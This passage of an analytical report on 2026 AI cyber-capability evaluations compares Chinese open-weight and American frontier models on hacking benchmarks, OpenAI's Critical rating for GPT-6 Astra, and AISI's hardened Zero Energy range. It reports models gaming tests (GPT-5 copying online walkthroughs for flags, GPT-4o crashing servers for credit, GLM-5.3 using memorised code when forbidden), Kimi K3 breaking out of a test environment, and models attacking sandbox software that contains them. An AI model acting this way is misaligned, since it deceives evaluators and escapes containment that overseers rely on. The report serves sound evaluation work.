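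The joint assessment doesn't give a lag in months, but earlier results on the same range allow a rough estimate. Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16 steps, and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, from April, averaged 22. Kimi K3's 17 steps fall between them, which suggests a lag of three to five months. The institutes' phrase "significantly below" the frontier is consistent with a lag this short because the leading models improved a lot in those months.

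The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They had only a week, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. CAISI placed Kimi K3 on its cyber scale using ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wider than for the other models, which had results from more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The institutes updated the page on 12 August, and Moonshot has since published the parameters under a custom licence, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes. AISI had said it would then run Kimi K3 through the same tests as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. No fuller joint assessment appears to have followed.

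Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 broke out of one of AISI's test environments but did not try to breach other companies' websites.

### What the developers claimed

DeepSeek's technical report rates V4 Pro much more highly than the institutes do. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On tests absent from DeepSeek's report, CAISI found it clearly weaker. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which the model did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the poor results.

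In software engineering, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark that models may have seen in training, and by 16 on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built. Familiarity with the public tasks could explain the difference, though PortBench may just be harder.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes the model as designed for "frontier intelligence" in long coding jobs, knowledge work and reasoning, which is too vague to test and doesn't mention hacking.

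In August, Z.ai made detailed claims about GLM-5.3's hacking ability. It reported 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it conceded a clear gap in writing exploits, with 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% in CAISI's runs, so on Z.ai's own figures GLM-5.3 was roughly as good at writing exploits as Anthropic's model had been in April.

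### Whether outsiders confirmed GLM-5.3's ability

Outside tests mostly support Z.ai's account. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, about four months behind the American frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October and found the model more than twice as able to develop attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The Japanese result is consistent with the ExploitBench scores, where Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 is about two and a half times CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2.

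Anthropic also tested the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it has strong abilities of the kind that led the company to restrict Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Two equally able models would differ by six or more exploits over half the time. Kimi K3 scored zero on a related private test, consistent with its failure to reach code execution in July.

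Anthropic is a competitor and wants governments to regulate AI, so it benefits from a frightening account of a free rival. But it also sells a premium model, so it has little to gain from announcing that a free one is nearly as good. The gap of roughly four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 also matches CAISI's estimate.

Harder tests suggest a longer lag between open-weight and closed models. Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The company compared this with a progression it had seen in closed models since GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

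In other tests, Chinese models do not lag. The Israeli security firm A Security built web applications with planted flaws and realistic defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But each application had only 14 flaws, so DeepSeek's 93% and the next models' 86% differ by one flaw per run. The comparison included no Anthropic model.

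Later Chinese models may be harder to place on any of these scales. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the parameters. These steps followed a Chinese government proposal to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If this continues, the measured lag will grow even if the companies are no further behind, because it covers only models that developers release.

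### Answers found online

Some models have scored points on hacking tests by finding solutions online. In November 2025 CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its past evaluations for cheating, and staff checked each successful case by hand. Many Cybench challenges come from old competitions, and players have published walkthroughs of them. GPT-5 solved three challenges by finding such material online, and its predecessor o3 solved one this way. Once, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched the text for the format of the flag, and submitted what it found.

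No Chinese model did this in the logs, which included two versions of DeepSeek's R1 and an Alibaba model. CAISI noted that the cheating models were newer and more capable agents, so the difference may reflect ability more than inclination to cheat. Every model tried guessing flags on at least one challenge, but none guessed correctly.

The three answers that GPT-5 looked up would favour the American model slightly in the comparison if they were part of the 74% score that CAISI reported in September 2025. CAISI has not said whether they were. Even if GPT-5 tried each of the 40 challenges only once, removing those answers would lower its score to about 66%, still far above DeepSeek's 40%.

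CVE-Bench, an older benchmark that CAISI includes in its cyber scale along with Cybench, had a different scoring problem. It asks a model to exploit a particular known flaw, but the scoring program checks only for the effect, such as a server that stops responding. GPT-4o got credit by flooding a server with random data until it went down. Several other American models also found ways around the intended flaw. CAISI said it would adopt the fixes that the benchmark's developers had since made.

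Cutting off internet access solves only part of the problem, because a model may remember the answer from training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, because the model could spot the changes by recalling the original version. Irregular had not forbidden this, and in some runs the model used its memory only to support a finding it had already made. In separate tests Irregular did forbid copying from memory, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly did it anyway. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so the practice doesn't necessarily distort estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind them. But it means that scores on famous open-source software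 overstate how well any model would do on code it has never seen.

### A trade department grading foreign rivals

CAISI is charged with both testing models and defending American industry, which is most awkward when the models belong to foreign rivals. It tests Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, thanked the president and announced that "American AI dominates", according to Cybernews. His comment makes it harder to see CAISI as a neutral tester.

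The report's cost comparison is open to criticism. It claimed that an American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, but Cybernews pointed out that this set GPT-5-mini, a small model, against the very large V3.1. CAISI defended the comparison by saying that the two performed at a similar level. That is a reasonable basis for comparing costs, but the comparison also produced the result that Lutnick would have wanted.

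CAISI's later work makes deliberate bias less likely. In May 2026 it compared costs in much the same way and found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than OpenAI's small model on five of seven benchmarks. In July it reported that GLM-5.2's hacking lag was four months, no longer than AISI's estimate, and published evidence that American models had been looking up answers. AISI, a British institute with no mandate to promote American companies, used its own tasks and reached nearly the same result for GLM-5.2. The two institutes differ more on V4 Pro. CAISI's estimate of the lag is three months longer than AISI's estimate from short tasks, but results from AISI's own cyber range support the longer estimate.

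It also isn't clear which estimate of the lag Lutnick's department would prefer, because a long lag makes American companies look good, while a short one strengthens the case for treating Chinese models as a threat.

Politics could still influence what gets tested and how officials describe the results. The September report found American and Chinese models close on science and mathematics, but the secretary's summary left that out. Private benchmarks such as PortBench also require some trust, because DeepSeek can't check its score on them. This is less of a problem for hacking, because CTF-Archive and ExploitBench are public, so DeepSeek could run its model on them and publish the results.

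## GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI's own rating and Irregular's tests

In July 2026 the leading American models averaged 76% on the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitBench. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the highest cyber level in its rulebook, and two days later it released the model with limits on hacking requests. Irregular tested Astra and found it far stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns hardened targets, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one.

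### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, ties a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. A hardened system is one whose owner has fixed known weaknesses and switched on extra protections.

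OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two ways for a model to qualify as Critical. It can find zero-days of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, without human help. Or it can invent a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, at the same level in July. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

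OpenAI therefore went from its first High model to its first Critical one in about seven months. The levels are a developer's judgements and have no unit of distance between them, so this is not a growth rate like AISI's doubling time. OpenAI also said it was "treating" the earlier models as High, which a developer can do as a precaution, but said outright that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

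### OpenAI's evidence

The perfect ExploitBench score is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. Astra had five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and got full credit for a flaw if any attempt ended with Astra running its own code. A model with a 56% chance of success on each attempt would have an even chance of scoring 100%.

OpenAI also suspects that the score is inflated, because Astra may have learned about the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to run its code.

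OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra ran its own code far more often than Sol did and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. Memorized training data can't explain these results, so they are much better evidence than those from the first version, although all 20 flaws are in one program and OpenAI ran the test itself.

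Several other benchmarks showed gains:

- SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering on 262 compiled programs. Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts and Sol 68.7%. The 262 programs are variants of only 19 originals, so they are a less varied test than their number suggests.
- On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. That is about 368 of its 869 flaws. Claude Mythos Preview had exploited 157 of 898 in Anthropic's test, but with a two-hour limit on each. OpenAI set no time limit and used a revised version, so the two results aren't a fair comparison.
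- Sandbox Bench has 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses to contain its own models, and all but one of the flaws in them were zero-days. Astra broke 10 and Sol one. OpenAI says its real systems have further layers of protection around such software.

The strongest evidence came from two long trials on real products. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer) and told it to break into each. Astra could use the web and up to 64 copies of itself. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the work.

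After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then realised that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. That took another 12 hours. When the browser opened a web page, the finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra took less than 12 hours to build an attack on the operating system that gave an ordinary user full control.

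These trials address the objection that many of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview had some security protections switched off. But OpenAI doesn't name the products or say how many other targets it tried, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra succeeded on two targets out of two or two out of twenty. It's also unclear how much machine time the attacks took. If all 64 copies had worked on the browser for the full 41 hours, the total would have been about 2,600 hours.

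OpenAI's published results are also for a less restricted model than most customers get. They are for the version that vetted defenders get through its Daybreak programme, while the version available at launch refuses to write exploits.

### Irregular's three suites

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the newest and most demanding suite. The model faces a real system, such as a physical phone, a router or a current version of a popular database, with its normal defences turned on where the setup allows. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. It sets a goal, such as reading a phone's messages, and hides a flag that proves the model reached it. Some challenges use older software with known flaws, which tests writing exploits more than finding flaws.

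Irregular also sets traps that detect partial success. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to see which apps are on the phone, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has almost certainly got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a suite of complete operations based on real incidents. The simulated organisations have employees the model can try to deceive and monitoring tools that react to an intruder. This makes the suite more realistic in one respect than the undefended networks AISI used in the spring, though Irregular admits that a simulation can't fully reproduce real defences. The third suite, the Atomic Challenges, consists of narrow tasks.

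Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's system card give these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (7 challenges) | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
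| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra leads Sol on CyScenarioBench because it completed three more scenarios and succeeded more consistently. On the scenarios that each model completed at least once, Astra succeeded in 66% of attempts on average and Sol in 45%.

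The Atomic Challenges left little room to measure improvement. Sol was already close to the maximum on network attacks, and Astra reached 100% in two of the three categories. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, so the two it never solved must both be in the third category, evasion.

Evasion scores barely changed, although there was plenty of room for improvement. GPT-5.5 had scored 54% in April, so three successive OpenAI models have scored between 51% and 54%. Irregular may have changed the tasks in that time, but there is no sign that the models got better at concealment as they got better at writing exploits.

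On FrontierCyber, Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One let it run code on a widely used open-source database server, and Irregular reproduced the flaw in the latest release. Another, on an up-to-date phone, let an app change or delete text messages when it only had permission to read them. A third let Astra run code through a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox.

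Irregular does not say how many of the 86 solutions used new flaws rather than known ones, so the total is not a count of zero-days. It estimated that Astra's successful solutions cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming the same price per token. The estimate therefore reflects how much text the models needed, and the actual saving depends on what OpenAI charges.

### Why the difficulty tiers did not work for Sol

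Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, so the tiers don't seem to reflect how difficult the challenges were for Sol.

Irregular has to predict how hard a challenge will be before any model attempts it, because nobody knows in advance how to break a real, current system. It bases the prediction on the programming language, how much of the code the model can see, how closely researchers have already examined the software, how many steps an attack is likely to need and how strong the defences are. For a phone, it starts from similar software, such as a browser, and adjusts the score for the device.

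Chance probably doesn't explain Sol's flat results. Irregular's report doesn't give the size of each tier, but tiers of 43, 107, 69 and 7 challenges would match every published figure, and other possible sizes are similar. If Sol's true success rate on 43 Easy challenges were 30%, it would solve six or fewer only about 1% of the time.

Astra's results fit the tiers slightly better. It solved far more of the Easy challenges than of the others, but it did better on Hard than on Medium. With tiers of these sizes, that difference could easily be luck, though the predictions still didn't separate Medium from Hard for either model.

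The improvement was also uneven across difficulty tiers. Astra's odds of success were about ten times Sol's on Easy challenges, 2.4 times on Medium and three times on Hard. CAISI's scoring formula assumes that difficulty is a single scale, in which case a better model's odds would rise by roughly the same factor in each tier. Sol probably fell just short of solving many Easy challenges, for reasons the predicted scores didn't account for.

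Irregular warns that individual predictions can be wrong, and Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how Irregular compares its predictions with the results after each run. Irregular could then move challenges between tiers, but a tier based on which challenges models failed would no longer be an independent measure of difficulty. For now, "39% on Hard" shows that Astra solved many challenges that Irregular expected to be hard, but it is weak evidence of how hard they were.

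The overall result, 86 challenges solved by Astra against 34 by Sol, doesn't depend on the tiers, and it is the most reliable finding because both models attempted the same challenges. However, Irregular's rule is to compare models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time, because challenges get easier as flaws become public. It used the same version for both models but gives no date for Sol's runs. If they were a month or two earlier, Astra had a slight advantage, but hardly enough to explain its 52 extra solutions. The tests had no public internet access, and Astra's training data ended before June.

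### Whether Astra meets the Critical definition

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws. "Consistently" overstates the result, since Astra failed 140 of 226 challenges. Irregular added that these abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

This result doesn't quite contradict OpenAI's rating. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", and its tests may have used a stricter standard than OpenAI's definition, which uses only the word "hardened". The testing effort may also have differed. OpenAI let up to 64 agents work for as long as 41 hours, while Irregular published neither its token budget nor its number of attempts. If OpenAI's browser attack worked on the official release, Astra can defeat at least one hardened target, and failures on other targets don't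 disprove that.

The failures suggest that such successes are uncommon, but seven Elite challenges are too few to estimate how uncommon. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven 13% of the time.

The remaining dispute is whether Astra can attack "many" hardened systems without help. OpenAI has published evidence of attacks on two hardened products, a browser and an operating system. The zero-days in V8 and the Sandbox Bench software are additional flaws, but breaking one component is less than breaking into a whole protected system. OpenAI may have more evidence that it hasn't published. The published evidence shows that Astra can attack some hardened systems without help. The claim that it can attack many is plausible but not established.

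There is less public evidence for the other route to Critical, which is carrying out a new attack from start to finish on a hardened target, given a broad goal. Irregular's scenarios test something similar, but they are simulations and Irregular doesn't describe them as hardened. AISI's December announcement that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network is more direct evidence.

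OpenAI's plain-language version of the rating is also looser than the formal one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The formal definition doesn't include that condition, but it does require that the systems be critical and that the exploits cover all levels of severity, which the plain version leaves out.

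The Critical rating is still reasonable, but it is better read as a cautious decision about safeguards than as a measurement of Astra's hacking ability. Its purpose is to decide which safeguards a model needs, and waiting for proof that a model can break into many critical systems would defeat that purpose. The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections, but it also advertises the model to the security teams OpenAI wants as customers.

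### What Irregular's clients and its secrecy mean for the results

OpenAI, whose model Irregular was judging, is also one of Irregular's clients. Irregular's *Publications* lists tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models going back to February 2025. Both the Astra report and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* thank OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security.

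Even so, the main results don't appear to favour OpenAI. The finding about hardened targets weakens the case for the Critical rating, and OpenAI published that finding in its system card. Irregular also has an interest in showing that FrontierCyber, which it launched in June, can detect large differences between models, and Astra's results served that interest well.

Readers also don't know how much control OpenAI had over the text of Irregular's report on Astra. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular didn't say whether OpenAI had the same right over its report. Irregular hasn't always been open about its own problems either. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that in August the firm declined to say whether clients other than the three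 already known were affected when models broke into real systems during its tests.

Secrecy keeps the challenges out of training data and hides the flaws from attackers, but it also means that nobody else can rerun the tests, check that a challenge belongs in its tier or judge whether an expert would find a "widely deployed" database easy to break.

Some of this loss is temporary. Once maintainers fix the flaws, Irregular could publish the details, and outsiders could judge how hard the flaws were to find. Anthropic made later checks easier by publishing hashes of its unpublished findings on Mythos Preview. Irregular's Astra report includes no hashes, so readers will have to trust the firm about which flaws the model found and when. The failed challenges, which would show what "fully hardened" means, will probably remain private for longer.

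### Other developers' models and other testers

Irregular's early tests are hard to compare because the suite kept changing. Its 2025 evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 used 48 challenges in areas such as web hacking and cryptography, before Irregular introduced the scenarios. CyScenarioBench is the only suite with a useful range of published scores from two developers. Most of those scores come from Epoch's comparison, and the ones for Sol and Astra come from Irregular.

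| Model | Developer | CyScenarioBench, average success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

Sol is a weak baseline for Astra because it scored almost the same as GPT-5.5. Mythos 5, which came out three months before Astra, is a stronger one. In the benchmark results Doroshenko compiles in a newsletter, it led nine models before Astra arrived. Astra scored 22 points higher than Mythos 5, a large gap, although ten scenarios are too few to measure it precisely. OpenAI's models went from completing no scenarios to succeeding in most attempts in nine months, but much of that progress came with just two models, GPT-5.5 and Astra.

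Other specialist firms neither confirm nor contradict Astra's position. Axios reported no rankings from Wiz or Vals AI. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, has its own ranking, the Cyber Weapon Index. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model carried out a complete attack on a real network without help. It also argues that testers should rate the whole system, including the model's tools and scaffold, because a model tested alone seems less dangerous than it is. If that is right, the firms' rankings could disagree even when every firm tests carefully.

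The closest thing to an independent check is a comparison of the spring models by XBOW, which sells automated hacking tests. It measured how often models found vulnerabilities and how often they missed them. The Decoder put Mythos Preview's odds of success near 11 to 1 (about 92%) and GPT-5.5's at roughly 7.5 to 1 (about 88%). Older models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were between 2 and 5 to 1. In Irregular's scenarios, Mythos Preview was just ahead of GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 was well behind. The two firms tested different skills but ranked these three models in the same order.

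That agreement may not extend to defensive work. Endor Labs, a software security company, called Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's general-release counterpart to Mythos 5, "middling" on its test of security-related coding, where the model produced working code in 59.8% of tasks. A high rank at breaking into systems is therefore weak evidence that a model will be good at repairing them.

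## Zero Energy: the hardened network solved in late 2026

In September, Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network, in every run that finished. AISI had designed the network to have no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July, failed every time.

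This is the best published evidence that a model can work out a new attack on a whole network without help. But it comes from one small, unmonitored network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start.

### A network with no planted route

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, which simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture.

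The network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing the accounts and computers on a company network. Each forest has its own administrators, so an intruder who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators do their privileged work from a dedicated machine, computers sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and the network runs endpoint protection, which automatically blocks suspicious activity.

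Each model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a network connection but no company login. AISI told it to recover the hash, a scrambled form, of the main administrator's password in the research domain, and gave no hints. A run counted as a success if the model supplied the correct hash, according to Curs de Guvernare.

The builders of The Last Ones, the corporate network that Claude Mythos Preview first finished in April, laid out a 32-step path through it. With a planted path, testers know the range is solvable and can give credit for partial progress. AISI had neither advantage on Zero Energy. The NCSC's design review found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which took this from another outlet's summary. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether the models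 were too weak or the network was secure.

Success on this kind of range is more informative because the models weren't following a trail left for them. The range was also new, and AISI ran the tests with the internet off, so the models couldn't have looked up a solution the way GPT-5 did on some of CAISI's challenges.

AISI wrote in its technical report that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had never seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, but models had less need for it there. The Last Ones, for example, could be solved with known methods. The new behaviour is good evidence of what the Astra models can do, but weaker evidence that other models, such as Mythos Preview, could not have done the same.

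### What 12 successes in 12 runs can establish

| Model | Successful runs | Lower limit on true success rate (95% confidence) | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 76% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is good evidence that its true success rate on this network is above 78%. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each run succeeds in all 12 with probability *p*¹², which is less than 5% whenever *p* is below 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.78. The slightly stricter method used to calculate the intervals for The Last Ones gives a lower limit of 74%.

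An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes the problem as unrelated to the test, so AISI had good reason to leave the run out. Counting it as a failure would lower the limit from 76% to 66%, which is still high.

These limits apply only to further runs on Zero Energy. All the runs shared one network and its mistakes, so they are a sample of one for estimating what share of hardened networks GPT-6.2 Astra could take over. By the same formula, one success in one trial gives a lower limit of 5%, and even that assumes AISI picked Zero Energy at random from all hardened networks. AISI would need to test more networks to raise this limit, since more runs on Zero Energy wouldn't change it.

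Help Net Security, Mathur and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, all report that Sol failed every attempt, but not how many it made. Five failures would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, and 12 failures with one as high as 22%. The number of attempts matters less for the comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if Sol made only three attempts, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's if the two models were equally good is 1 in 455.

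Sol was therefore almost certainly worse, but the jump from no successes to all successes probably exaggerates the difference. An attack on a network has to get past many obstacles, so small gains on each one multiply. If Zero Energy had ten obstacles and a model got past each one 75% of the time, it would finish about 6% of its runs. At 99% per obstacle, it would finish about 90%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how steady improvement can look sudden on a pass-or-fail range. On Irregular's scenarios, Astra's average success rate was about twice Sol's.

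The Astra models also differed in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% below GPT-6 Astra's, less than three months after OpenAI began releasing the older model. Cost is a better comparison than time, because run times depend partly on how fast OpenAI's servers were running. But cost also depends on OpenAI, since AISI calculated it from OpenAI's public prices.

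### Only OpenAI's models have tried it

AISI has published Zero Energy results for three models, all from OpenAI, and plans to test models from other companies, according to The Jakarta Post. Until then, it will be unclear whether the result applies to frontier models in general or comes from something particular to OpenAI's training.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* described the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may well be true, but these results don't show it, because AISI tested Mythos Preview on a different range in April. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, and AISI hasn't reported results for any of them on Zero Energy.

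Tests of other developers' models would also help with a possible conflict of interest. SpecterOps, which helped build the range, works with OpenAI, whose models solved it. SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) describes their partnership on advanced skills training and red teaming, which means attacking systems with permission to find their weaknesses. SpecterOps also takes part in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security professionals. There is no sign that OpenAI saw the range in advance, but its models may have been better prepared for the style of network that SpecterOps designs. A strong result from another developer's model would make that less of a concern.

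### What made the network easier to attack

The most serious flaw was a misconfigured router. AISI had meant the models to reach the internal machines only after compromising the outward-facing ones. Because of the error, they could reach internal servers from the start, including the ones that control the company's accounts, although they still had no login credentials. AISI's review missed the mistake.

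AISI calls this "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if somebody had already broken in. The result therefore overstates how well the models would do from outside, though it is unclear by how much, since the stage they skipped might have been easy or the hardest part. Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. Models also start inside the network in The Last Ones, so the two results are comparable in that respect.

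The error also weakens the case for calling Zero Energy hardened, but it doesn't make the range unrealistic, because ordinary companies make serious mistakes like this too. Specialists built the network over five months with help from a government cyber agency, and nobody noticed the error. AISI says the next version will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should show how much the head start mattered.

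The models' second advantage was that no person or AI system responded to their attacks. Endpoint protection worked automatically, but Zero Energy had no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems for intruders. Zero Energy is therefore only a partial step towards the defended ranges that AISI announced in April.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would fit between five in the afternoon and nine the next morning, and GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would fit into a weekend. A company whose security staff work office hours might discover such an attack only after it was over, while a good team on duty all night would have hours to cut off the intruder, if it noticed. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. The test didn't measure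 whether the models could stay hidden, and Irregular's September results suggest that concealment was Astra's weak point.

AISI also disabled virtualization-based security, which isolates sensitive parts of Windows from the rest of the system, because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This turned off Credential Guard, which protects login secrets. The models' goal was to obtain a login secret, so the missing protection may have helped them, though by an unknown amount. Not all companies use these features, but a well-hardened one probably would.

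The computers were also missing every security update from September 2026 onwards, so they were at least two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This probably helped the models less than it would have helped a human attacker, who could look up the flaws that those updates fixed. The models had no internet access, and GPT-6 Astra's training data ended before June, so it would have had to rediscover the flaws itself. GPT-6.2 Astra may have more recent training data, in which case the old software would have helped it more.

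### Where the network was merely different

AISI acknowledged that a network run entirely on the company's own machines is unusual today. Most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. These services would remove some weaknesses and add others, so it's hard to say whether their absence helped the models.

Zero Energy also had no real users to deceive and no forgotten systems that had gone years without updates, both of which can help an attacker on a real network. But the range was small, so the models had less to search and fewer ways to get lost. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. If so, the result is more worrying for an average company than the word "hardened" suggests, though it still isn't evidence about companies with the strongest defences.

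The narrow goal makes the result look like stronger evidence of a complete attack than it is. Criminals want data or money, and a password hash is only a means to them. After taking control of the research domain, a model would still have to find the valuable files and get them out unnoticed. The range didn't test those steps, though they may well be easier than the earlier ones.

### Safeguards and effort

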